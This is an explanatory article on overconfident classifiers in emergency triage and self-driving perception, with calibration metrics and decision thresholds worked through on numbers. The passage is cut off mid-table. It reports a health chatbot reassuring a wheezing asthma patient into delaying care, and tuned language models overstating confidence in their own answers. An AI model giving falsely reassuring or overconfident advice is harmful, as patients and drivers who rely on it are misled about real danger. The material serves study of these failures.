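# Overconfident classifiers in medical triage and autonomous driving: how their errors reach decisions and what harm follows

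## Confidence scores and the decisions that depend on them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort patients' symptoms by urgency, or label part of a camera image as pedestrian, car or background. It usually also gives a confidence score, which is its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Hospitals, health apps and carmakers use classifiers to help decide who needs care first and whether the road ahead is clear. A classifier is overconfident when its scores are higher than the rate at which it is right, either overall or for a particular kind of case. Anyone who relies on those scores will then underestimate the risk of error.

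*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a study of OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, includes the case of a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for twelve hours. Four doses from a rescue inhaler have helped only partly, and the patient can exhale at 320 litres a minute, compared with a personal best of 520. Physicians said the patient should go to the emergency department at once. In most runs, the chatbot instead recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often with the reassurance that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

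Suppose a car is steering itself into fog with a person in the driver's seat. A slower vehicle is ahead, but the camera software reports nothing and the car holds its speed. This case is a composite that draws on a defect investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), into Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD). In some of the crashes that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". A later letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), lists glare, fog and airborne dust among the conditions at issue.

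The key error in both cases is a miss, or false negative, in which the system fails to report a real emergency or obstacle. A false alarm, or false positive, is usually noticed because a doctor examines a healthy patient or the car brakes for nothing. After a miss, the patient waits or the car drives on, just as they would after a correct all-clear. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) therefore write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a miss "leaves no trace at run time".

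Neither case proves overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated system will be wrong on about 45% of the answers to which it assigns 55% confidence. Showing overconfidence requires comparing recorded confidence scores with outcomes across many cases. The prompt in the asthma study included a request for a confidence score between 0 and 100%, but the supplementary tables list only the triage choices, and neither NHTSA document gives any scores.

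### Where the number comes from

A neural network classifier produces a raw number, z, for each category. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of category k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all categories j. If a triage network with three categories produces 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the raw numbers are three times as large, at 6, 3 and 0, it gives 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. The categories are ranked in the same order, but the network now looks nearly certain. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns a single raw number into a probability, and like softmax it takes no account of how often the network is right.

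An object detector is a classifier that looks for objects in a camera image or laser scan. It returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, and the software discards every box that scores below a decision threshold. The detector does not score empty space. A self-driving car usually concludes that its planned path is clear from the absence of boxes, so there may be no score to inspect when that conclusion is wrong.

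Confidence is harder to measure in language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), the confidence it states in its text, such as "80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. These can disagree within one model, and a patient using a chatbot sees only the text. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that the probability of a string of words is also not the probability of the medical decision it expresses, since different strings, such as "go to hospital" and "seek emergency care", can give the same advice. They trained a medical image model to apply softmax directly to the list of possible decisions. Its calibration error was up to ten times lower than that of a text-generating version of the same model,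 with similar accuracy on most tasks. Their model also had an extra trained component and more supervision per image, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

### Calibration, worked on ten cases

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with confidence p turn out to be correct in a share p of cases. If a calibrated classifier assigns urgency levels to a hundred patients, each with 90% confidence, about ninety of those levels should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong.

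In a hypothetical example, a program sorts ten patients into several urgency levels. It gives five of its assignments a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a score of 0.6, and two of those are right. Its accuracy is therefore 6 out of 10.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each group holds half the patients, so ECE is 0.15. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so the program is overconfident, but ECE alone does not show this because it ignores the direction of the gaps.

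The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. In the upper group, four right answers contribute 0.1² each and one wrong answer contributes 0.9², for a sum of 0.85. In the lower group, two right answers contribute 0.4² each and three wrong ones contribute 0.6² each, for a sum of 1.40. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten patients gives a Brier score of 0.225.

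A third measure, AUROC, describes how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The program's AUROC is 0.71, while random scores would average 0.5. The table keeps the ten answers fixed and changes only the scores.

| Scores for the two groups | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
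|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 60% | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 and 0.9 (inflated) | 60% | 0.71 | 0.345 | 0.343 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (recalibrated) | 60% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

Accuracy never changes. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that ranking doesn't change either under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. A high AUROC, which many medical AI papers lead with, is therefore no evidence of calibration. The last row has the reverse problem, with scores that are perfectly calibrated but don't help at all in finding the patients whose level is wrong. The Brier score reflects both faults, which is a reason to report it alongside ECE.

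The differences matter once a rule acts on the scores. Suppose a hospital accepts the program's triage level without review when the score is 0.85 or above. With the original scores, five patients skip review, and one of them has the wrong level. With the inflated scores, all ten skip review, and four have the wrong level. With the recalibrated scores, which are adjusted after training to match observed frequencies, all ten patients go to a nurse. This is an example of deferral, which means sending a case to a person, a second system or a cautious default action.

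A program can also have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still make the rare confident errors that are most dangerous in triage and driving. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions at 99.9999% confidence and gets one wrong. Its ECE is just under 0.001, which is very low. But at that confidence, a calibrated program would average one error per million predictions, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues' measure would associate this single error with a calibrated dataset a thousand times larger.

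ECE also leaves out the objects a detector misses, because it covers only the boxes the detector draws. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in bad weather and at night. At night one of them, YOLO11m, had an ECE of 0.014, which is close to perfect calibration, but missed 64% of the people in the images.

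### Why networks become overconfident

The oldest explanation for overconfidence is the training itself. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, and the usual loss for classification is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category. In the softmax example above, if the leading category is correct, the loss is 0.41 at 66.5% and 0.05 at 95%. The loss never reaches zero, so even after a network gets all its training examples right, training keeps scaling up its raw numbers to reduce the loss further. The network then makes mistakes on new cases, but its scores stay extreme. Guo and colleagues described the overconfidence of modern neural networks in 2017 and popularised a simple repair called temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by a constant fitted on separate data.

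Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, is a newer source of overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares language models trained with different rewards. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, as one would expect, because that reward does not penalize overstated confidence. Two rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models.

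Another cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. A softmax output does not automatically fall when the input is unusual, and a correction fitted on clear weather applies unchanged in snow. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Query2Uncertainty* by corrupting the sensor data of two detectors. Calibration error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera-based detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the one using lidar (laser ranging). Shift does not always worsen calibration. The three YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested had slightly lower ECE in fog, rain, snow and darkness than in clear daylight, even though they found fewer objects in most of those conditions.

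Language models become more overconfident during the tuning that makes them into assistants, part of which rewards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) documented that this tuning harmed calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six more recent open-weight models on multiple-choice questions before and after tuning. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The models also gave an answer higher confidence when the prompt presented it as their own than when a user supplied it, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the researchers asked. As one mechanism, they cite earlier findings that the reward models used in tuning give higher scores to confident-sounding responses, right or wrong. Their own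 comparison covers the whole tuning process, so it doesn't show how much of the harm to calibration comes from human preferences in particular.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a training method that made models' stated confidence better calibrated across 16 benchmarks. It is harder to find out how well calibrated the big commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

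### From symptoms to urgency to action

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In the United States 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is most urgent and 5 least. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which a nurse takes in order:

- A: Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, level 1.
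- B: Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C: How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
- D: Are the vital signs high-risk? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

The urgency level then determines which patients are seen first and often where in the department they go. Under-triage is assigning too low an urgency, and over-triage is assigning one that is too high. Under-referral is failing to send someone on to care they need.

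Software can enter this chain at the desk, by suggesting a level to the nurse, or much earlier, by advising a person at home. At the desk, staff have several chances to catch an error. The nurse can reject the suggestion. Decision point D is a second check, and the asthma patient would have triggered it because a heart rate of 102 is above the adult limit of 100 and 22 breaths a minute is above the limit of 20. If a patient gets worse in the waiting room, the nurse can change the level, and a physician eventually examines the patient.

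These safeguards are real but not strong. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct ESI level 59% of the time, and it warns that colleagues in crowded departments press nurses to downgrade patients. Physicians also have calibration problems. *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy* (Zwaan and Hautz, 2019), an editorial that predates the current generation of AI tools, notes that emergency doctors often never learn what happened to patients they admitted or sent home, so they lack the feedback that would correct their confidence.

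At home, most of these checks are missing. Only the patient and perhaps a relative read the advice, and an error may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, on the institution's own study of ChatGPT Health, the chatbot's explanations often named the dangerous findings while still reassuring the patient. The error was in judging how urgent those findings were. Reading the explanation closely might reveal the mismatch, but patients who rely on the chatbot may lack the medical knowledge to spot it.

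### From sensors to a planned path

A self-driving or driver-assistance system repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, and in some vehicles radar or lidar, record the surroundings. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a category, position, size, orientation and confidence score. The software drops the boxes that score below a threshold, and a tracker links the remaining ones from frame to frame to estimate each object's speed and direction. A planner then picks a path that avoids the tracked objects.

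If an object's score falls below the threshold, the object never reaches the planner unless the tracker has kept it from earlier frames. The right threshold depends on the weather. Taylor and colleagues found that a single setting meant to miss at most 20% of objects missed 25% in fog. Lowering the threshold recovers some of the missed objects but adds false alarms. Inflated box scores also cause errors, mostly by producing phantom obstacles. In the foggy-lane case, the overconfidence lies in treating the lack of a box as proof that the road is empty.

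Later frames may reveal the error, because the vehicle ahead grows larger in the image as the car approaches. A second type of sensor, such as radar, may also reveal it, but Tesla began moving from cameras plus radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced software meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

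In a supervised driving system, the driver is the last check and has far less time than a triage nurse. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres every second. The driver also has to know that something is wrong. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to step in. The agency has asked Tesla how its software identifies an obscured view, giving confidence scores as one example, but it is unclear from the letter whether a low score at any stage would have led to a warning. With nobody at the wheel, an uncertain system can only defer to another system or a remote operator, or make a cautious manoeuvre such as slowing down.

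## How a decision rule passes on an inflated confidence

A confidence score can do harm only after a rule turns it into an action. The simplest rule compares the score with a decision threshold. For example, a triage program might refer a patient to the emergency department whenever the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and a car might brake whenever the estimated probability of an obstacle does. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Once the threshold is set, simple arithmetic shows when inflated confidence does harm and how much.

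### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability of danger, meaning that the patient has an emergency or that something is in the car's path. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. If the program sends the patient home, the expected loss is p × C_miss, because there is a loss only if the emergency is real. If it refers the patient, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FA. Referral is the better choice when

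p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The threshold is 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and it falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so any common unit will do. Each harm is the difference in outcome between acting and not acting. In a colorectal cancer example from *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022), a missed cancer scores −100, a detected one −11 and a needless procedure −1. A miss is therefore 89 points worse than a detection, and a needless procedure is 1 point worse than no procedure, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 89), or about 1.1%.

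The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) rederives their threshold, 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting C_miss for B and C_FA for H gives the formula above. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one and orders a test only in between, which is an early form of deferral.

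Computer scientists usually credit the rule to Elkan (2001), who derived it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* from a table of costs. He pointed out that acting as if the less likely outcome were true can be the best choice. A triage program with a low threshold does this for most of the patients it refers.

In the derivation, p is the true probability. A program has only an estimate of p, and if that estimate is inflated, the derived threshold can be badly wrong.

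### A triage program that doubles the log-odds

Suppose a missed emergency is 49 times as harmful as a needless referral, so the threshold for referral is 1/50, or 2%. Suppose also that the program exaggerates by doubling the log-odds of every risk. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). In a yes-or-no classifier, the log-odds are the raw number z that goes into the sigmoid function, so doubling them is the same kind of inflation as scaling up the raw numbers.

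Doubling the log-odds squares the odds. A patient with a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. Squaring them gives 1 to 361, so the program shows a risk of about 0.28%. Its confidence that there is no emergency is then 99.7%, when it should be 95%.

The referral threshold is a displayed risk of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. At that threshold, the true odds are 1 to 7, which is a risk of 12.5%. The program therefore wrongly sends home everyone with a true risk between 2% and 12.5%.

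Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is 49q for sending home a patient with true risk q and 1 − q for referring them. Sending the patient home instead of referring them therefore adds a loss of 50 × (q − 0.02), which is 1.5 false alarms at a risk of 5% and 5.25 at 12.5%. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, miscalibration adds loss only when it changes the action. The added loss is then the distance between the true rate and the decision threshold, multiplied by the sum of the losses from one missed case and one false alarm.

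In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who consult the program, 5,000 have a true risk of 0.5%, 4,000 a risk of 5% and 1,000 a risk of 30%. On average, 525 of them have an emergency. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | People referred | Emergencies sent home | Total loss (in false alarms) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 5,000 | 25 | 5,725 | 0.0408 |
| Doubled log-odds | 1,000 | 225 | 11,725 | 0.0286 |
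| Refer everyone | 10,000 | 0 | 9,475 | 0.0332 |
| Refer no one | 0 | 525 | 25,725 | 0 |

Net benefit, in the last column, is a common yardstick for medical prediction models. It is the number of true positives per person minus the number of false positives per person, with the false positives weighted by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 2%, each needless referral has a weight of 1/49, so 49 of them cancel out one emergency found. The calibrated program's net benefit of 0.0408 is equivalent to finding 408 emergencies among the 10,000 people and making no needless referrals. Doubling the log-odds lowers the equivalent from 408 to 286.

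The doubled program ranks patients as well as the calibrated one, so its AUROC is the same. But it does worse than referring everyone, provided the hospital could handle ten thousand referrals at the same cost per referral. Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that a model beats referring everyone exactly when the event rate among the people it does *not* refer is below the threshold. Here 225 of the 9,000 people sent home have an emergency, a rate of 2.5%, which is above the threshold.

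To study such effects, Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated patients with known true risks, then shifted or stretched the log-odds, which left the patients' ranking unchanged. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. Models that underestimated risk sometimes did worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below the event rate, as in the table, where the event rate is 5.25%. Models that overestimated risk sometimes did worse than treating no one when the threshold was above the event rate. Net benefit fell less for models that ranked patients well and for thresholds near the event rate.

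Underconfidence was safer than overconfidence. Models whose predicted risks were too close to the average also lost net benefit, but they never did worse than either treating everyone or treating no one. If the program in the example halved the log-odds instead of doubling them, it would show the 0.5% group as 6.6% and refer everybody. That would add 3,750 to the calibrated program's loss, compared with 6,000 for doubling.

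Van Calster and Vickers also give cases from practice. One model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer in men referred for a biopsy, and at some thresholds below the event rate of 40.7% it was worse than assuming that every man had cancer. Another predicted whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contained only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers built it on 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 from Indiana. It stretched the log-odds almost as much as the doubling in the example, and at thresholds up to 15% it did worse than treating all patients as positive. Recalibration removed the harm, but Van Calster and Vickers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients, which overstates its benefit.

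### When one correction is enough

A distortion that affects every patient in the same way is easy to undo. Halving the log-odds, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, restores the true risks. The hospital could also leave the scores alone and lower the threshold. A true risk of 2% appears as odds of 1 to 2,401, or about 0.042%, so the program would refer anyone with a displayed risk above that.

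Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that both repairs remove the loss from miscalibration as long as the true rate never falls as the score rises. Both require measuring how scores relate to outcomes, so neither is less work. Elkan had already recommended finding a new threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, an older type of program that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

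Neither repair works fully if the distortion differs between groups. Suppose the program is calibrated for patients with typical symptoms but doubles the log-odds for those with unusual ones. When it reports a risk of 0.5%, that figure is correct for a typical patient, but the true risk for an unusual patient is 6.6%. If one in ten patients with this score has unusual symptoms, the overall rate of emergencies among them is 1.1%. Recalibration replaces 0.5% with 1.1%, which is correct on average but still below the 2% threshold, so all of these patients are sent home, including those with a 6.6% risk.

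Lowering the threshold to catch the unusual patients would do more harm than leaving it unchanged. Per thousand patients with this score, sending everyone home does more harm than treating each group correctly, and the difference is equivalent to about 230 false alarms. For referring everyone, the difference is equivalent to 675 false alarms, because 900 typical patients then make a needless trip. The program has to use something besides the score to tell the groups apart.

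Cases with the same score can have different true risks. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this spread the grouping loss, and show that no rule based on the score alone can remove the harm it causes. They suggest either training the model further or using multicalibration, which means calibrating within many subgroups at once. Multicalibration takes fewer resources, but it only helps with subgroups that the available data can identify.

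Rothblum and Yona found this problem in data on 2,159 patients from two trials on traumatic brain injury. Their model predicted death within six months and was well calibrated overall, but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission. The model's inputs did not include this oxygen shortage. For that group, using the model at some thresholds gave a lower net benefit than not using it.

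The proposed remedy is to choose a more cautious threshold when some miscalibration is likely but its direction is unknown. Let α be the largest gap expected between score and true rate in any score group. If the ordinary threshold t is larger than α (and smaller than 1 − α), it stays the same. If t lies between α/2 and α, the rule lowers it to 2t − α, and if t is below α/2, the rule is to act in every case. With the 2% threshold, a possible error of 3 percentage points lowers the threshold to 1%, and an error of 4 points lowers it to zero, so everyone is referred. A related formula, based on the average error instead of the largest, effectively removed the harm to the oxygen-deprived group. More cautious thresholds cause more false alarms, and in tests the largest-error version was often too cautious for a model that was already well calibrated.

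### Overconfidence that changes no decision

Much overconfidence is harmless because it doesn't change the decision. The doubled program shows the 0.5% group a risk of about 0.0025%, some 200 times too low, but these patients would also go home if it showed their true risk. It shows the 30% group a risk of 15.5% and still refers them. All of the added loss comes from the 4,000 people at 5%, whose displayed risk falls below the threshold although their true risk is above it.

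Average measures of calibration can't pick this out, because they take no account of where the threshold lies. The doubled program has an ECE of only 0.036. Two further variants show how misleading such a figure can be:

- A program that is calibrated except that it shows the 5% group as 1% has an ECE of 0.016. It sends all 4,000 of them home, for an added loss of 6,000.
- A program that is calibrated except that it shows the 30% group as 90% has an ECE of 0.06. It makes the same referrals as a perfectly calibrated program, for an added loss of zero.

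The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that risk-averse users look at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, so that the average does not hide a large error. Here that measure would favour the harmful program even more strongly, since its maximum error is 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the harmless one. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a measure that is very sensitive to extreme overconfidence. A calibrated program would score 1 and the doubled program scores about 106, but about 99 of that comes from the low-risk patients whom the program rightly sends home.

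Hoessly's check is more useful because it compares the event rate below the threshold with the threshold itself. The first variant fails at 2.5%, and the second passes at 0.5%. But a harmful program can also pass. If the 5% group had 2,000 members instead of 4,000, the event rate among those sent home would be 1.8%, and the first variant would pass while still sending all 2,000 home.

Scores near the threshold need the most accurate calibration because a small error there is enough to change the action. Each such change does little harm, since the true risk is also close to the threshold, but there may be many of them. Errors do serious harm when they make a high true risk appear very low.

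### Ten empty frames

Suppose a collision is as bad as 100,000 needless brakings. The car should then brake if the probability of an obstacle is above about 1 in 100,000, and drive on only if the path is at least 99.999% likely to be clear. A signal that the road is clear therefore implies that level of confidence, even if the software never computes a probability.

A single camera frame can't establish that the lane is clear with enough confidence. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the lane on one stretch of road in 1,000, and the detector misses such a vehicle in 10% of frames. After one frame in which the detector finds nothing, the probability that a vehicle is there is about 1 in 10,000, which is still too high. If misses in different frames are independent, each further empty frame divides the probability by about ten, so three empty frames bring it to about one in a million. The chance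 of missing the same vehicle ten times in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so the probability that a vehicle is there after ten empty frames is about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose that the detector never detects one in twenty stopped vehicles, perhaps because it is dark and foggy, and misses each of the others in 5.3% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The average miss rate is still 10%, so scoring frames one at a time would not distinguish this detector from the one with independent misses. But the chance of missing a vehicle in ten frames in a row is now 5%, and after ten empty frames the probability that a vehicle is there is about 1 in 20,000. That is five times the threshold and 500 million times the probability calculated by assuming independent misses.

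More frames of the same kind would not help, because the probability never falls below 1 in 20,000. With calibrated probabilities, the decision rule would call for braking on every stretch that looked empty. In practice, that means driving more slowly, adding a sensor that fails under different conditions, or avoiding such roads in such weather. The probabilities also have to be very exact at this threshold. Under Rothblum and Yona's worst-case rule, a possible calibration error of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to require braking everywhere.

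Real detectors make persistent errors. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, note that trackers usually treat misses as independent, although detections in neighbouring frames are highly correlated. In one recorded drive, a lidar-based detector missed a car for three time steps and then detected it again, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. They assume the tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car being there before the misses. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, three misses reduce that probability to 11%, so the tracker would treat a real car as probably gone. When they allowed for objects that stay undetectable for a while, the probability fell only to 87.5%. Their modified tracker also performed better with all three detectors they tried.

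The number of consecutive misses that leads to a crash depends on the vehicle and its speed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, where the tracker drops a known object after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a collision. If each miss had a 10% chance and were independent of the others, the probability of fourteen in a row would be one in 100 trillion, but a single bank of fog could cause all of them. This is why *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, requires an explicit formula linking the error rate in single frames to the rate of dangerous sequences. The formula may differ between driving conditions.

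Adding a second system runs into the same difficulty. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of at most one accident caused by sensing errors per billion hours of driving. To make that target testable, it relies on different sensing systems having approximately independent errors, and it argues that some pairs of sensors fail for unrelated reasons.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested whether separate neural networks make independent errors. Even when the networks differed in training data, design and starting weights, the correlation between their errors stayed close to 0.60. If two networks each fail 10% of the time with that correlation, they fail together 6.4% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Feeding the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced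 the correlation further, but not enough to gain the full benefit of redundancy. The results show that independence needs evidence, but the figure of 0.60 may not hold for a car that combines cameras with radar, because the tests used small image-classification tasks.

### Why deferral can fail

Overconfidence can weaken the protection that deferral offers, because the program uses the same inflated score to choose which doubtful cases to leave to a person.

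Suppose the triage program sends people home below a risk of 1%, refers them above 10%, and has a nurse telephone everyone in between. If the program doubles the log-odds, the nurse calls patients whose true risk is between 9.1% and 25%. Patients with a true risk between 1% and 9.1% go home without a call, so the nurse can't help them, however skilled.

Recalibration would repair this example because the distortion is uniform, but it doesn't always help. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that label images pixel by pixel, explains that calibration concerns averages, while deferral requires uncertainty to be high where individual errors occur. In its experiments, temperature scaling barely changed calibration error and did not improve deferral. The models' calibration error was already low, at just under 0.04, so scaling had little to correct.

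Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, note that the scores of an object detector's correct and false detections overlap considerably. Discarding uncertain boxes therefore means missing some real objects that the detector had found. Their method combines uncertainty about an object's category with uncertainty about its position, and it recognised 36–60% more failures than conventional approaches on three driving datasets. It works only on boxes that the detector has drawn, so it can't help when the detector draws no box around an object.

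### What if nobody agrees on the costs?

All of these calculations start from a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, and one can reasonably object that nobody knows the true ratio. A missed heart attack might be as bad as 49 needless trips to hospital, or 500, and a patient who lives alone may choose a different number from a hospital manager. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold has no link to the real harms and benefits of the action.

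Evidence from medicine supports this objection. Guidelines on whether to continue blood thinners after a clot commonly describe a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated those figures. In their own model, a patient who gives the side effects of treatment twice as much weight has a treatment threshold twice as high. Outside medicine, Elkan found a basic mistake in the cost table of a widely used bank-loan dataset. The table assigned different costs to refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one, even though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

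For driving, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues consider the harm from missed and false detections too hard to define, so they limit one kind of error instead, such as by losing at most 1% of the correct detections. Choosing that limit is still a judgement, but engineers and regulators may find it easier to agree on.

People can often agree that a program harms patients without agreeing exactly how much worse one error is than another. If a missed emergency is between 19 and 99 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold lies between 5% and 1%. At a threshold of 1%, the doubled program wrongly sends home patients with true risks from 1% to 9.1%. At 5%, it wrongly sends home those with true risks from 5% to 18.7%. Patients with a true risk between 5% and 9.1% therefore get the wrong advice under every ratio in the range.

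*Calibrating Where It Matters* (McKenna and Carse, 2024) turns this reasoning into a method. The designers of a skin-cancer classifier may not know exactly how much harm each kind of error does in every clinic, but they can be sure that calling a malignant lesion benign is worse than the reverse. The threshold must therefore be below 50%, and calibration matters most in that range. McKenna and Carse fitted temperature scaling only to images with a predicted cancer risk below 50%. For one network, the calibration error in that range was 0.026 before scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 0.008 and their version to 0.006, though their version left a larger error above 50%. For a second network, the gain over ordinary scaling was very small. The 0–50% range is also wide for a triage program whose threshold is around 2%.

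The driving example is less robust. If a collision is only as bad as 10,000 needless brakings, the threshold for braking rises to a risk of 1 in 10,000, and driving on at a risk of 1 in 20,000 is the right choice. The independence assumption still makes the car's confidence far too high, but whether that causes a wrong decision depends on how much worse a collision is than a needless braking, which people may reasonably dispute.

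### When to blame overconfidence

To blame a harm on overconfidence, an investigator needs to establish four things:

1. **The system stated or implied a confidence.** It may have given a number, used words such as "certainly not urgent", or sent a road-clear signal that only makes sense if the risk is very low. A program that merely lists possible diagnoses, with no ranking or advice, may do none of these.
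2. **The confidence exceeded the observed frequency in such cases.** One error is not enough, since calibrated programs make them too. The investigator needs a group of comparable cases and has to define "comparable" without using the outcome, because in a group chosen for its errors any program looks overconfident.
3. **The decision rule acted on it.** If a nurse never saw the score and sent the patient home because the department was full, the score did no harm. The rule can also be a person who trusts the advice.
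4. **A calibrated score would have changed the action.** A patient with a true risk of 0.5% would go home under the 2% threshold however inflated the program's confidence was. One with a true risk of 5% would not.

A triage program's decisions alone don't show whether it misjudges the risk or gives too little weight to missed emergencies. The doubled program, which misjudges the risk, sends home exactly the same patients at a threshold of 2% as a perfectly calibrated program does at 12.5%. The calibrated program's threshold would be right if a miss were only seven times as bad as a false alarm, so it gives too little weight to missed emergencies. Telling the two faults apart requires the recorded scores, the threshold in force at the time and the outcomes of enough similar cases.

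## Benchmark measurements of confidence in medical triage

A benchmark compares a model's scores with reference answers across many cases. It can reveal overconfidence but not harm, because no patient acts on the output. The tests published in 2026 found overconfidence in some language models and underconfidence in others. A few models showed both, depending on the question or the kind of patient.

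### Confidence on severe errors

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, built the largest of these tests, EHR2Dial-Triage, from 4,041 visits in a research database of emergency department records. For each visit, one language model played the triage clinician and another played the patient. The patient model could reveal only facts from the hospital record, such as symptoms, pain and medication, and a verifier checked each fact against its source. A typical conversation had eight rounds of question and answer. Eleven models then read the same conversations from 1,013 of the visits and scored each of the five ESI levels. The level with the highest score counted as the model's answer.

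The table shows how many patients each model under-triaged and how well its triage levels agreed with the recorded ones. An agreement score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Errors of several levels lower the score more than errors of one level.

| Model | Under-triaged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62.1% | 0.05 |
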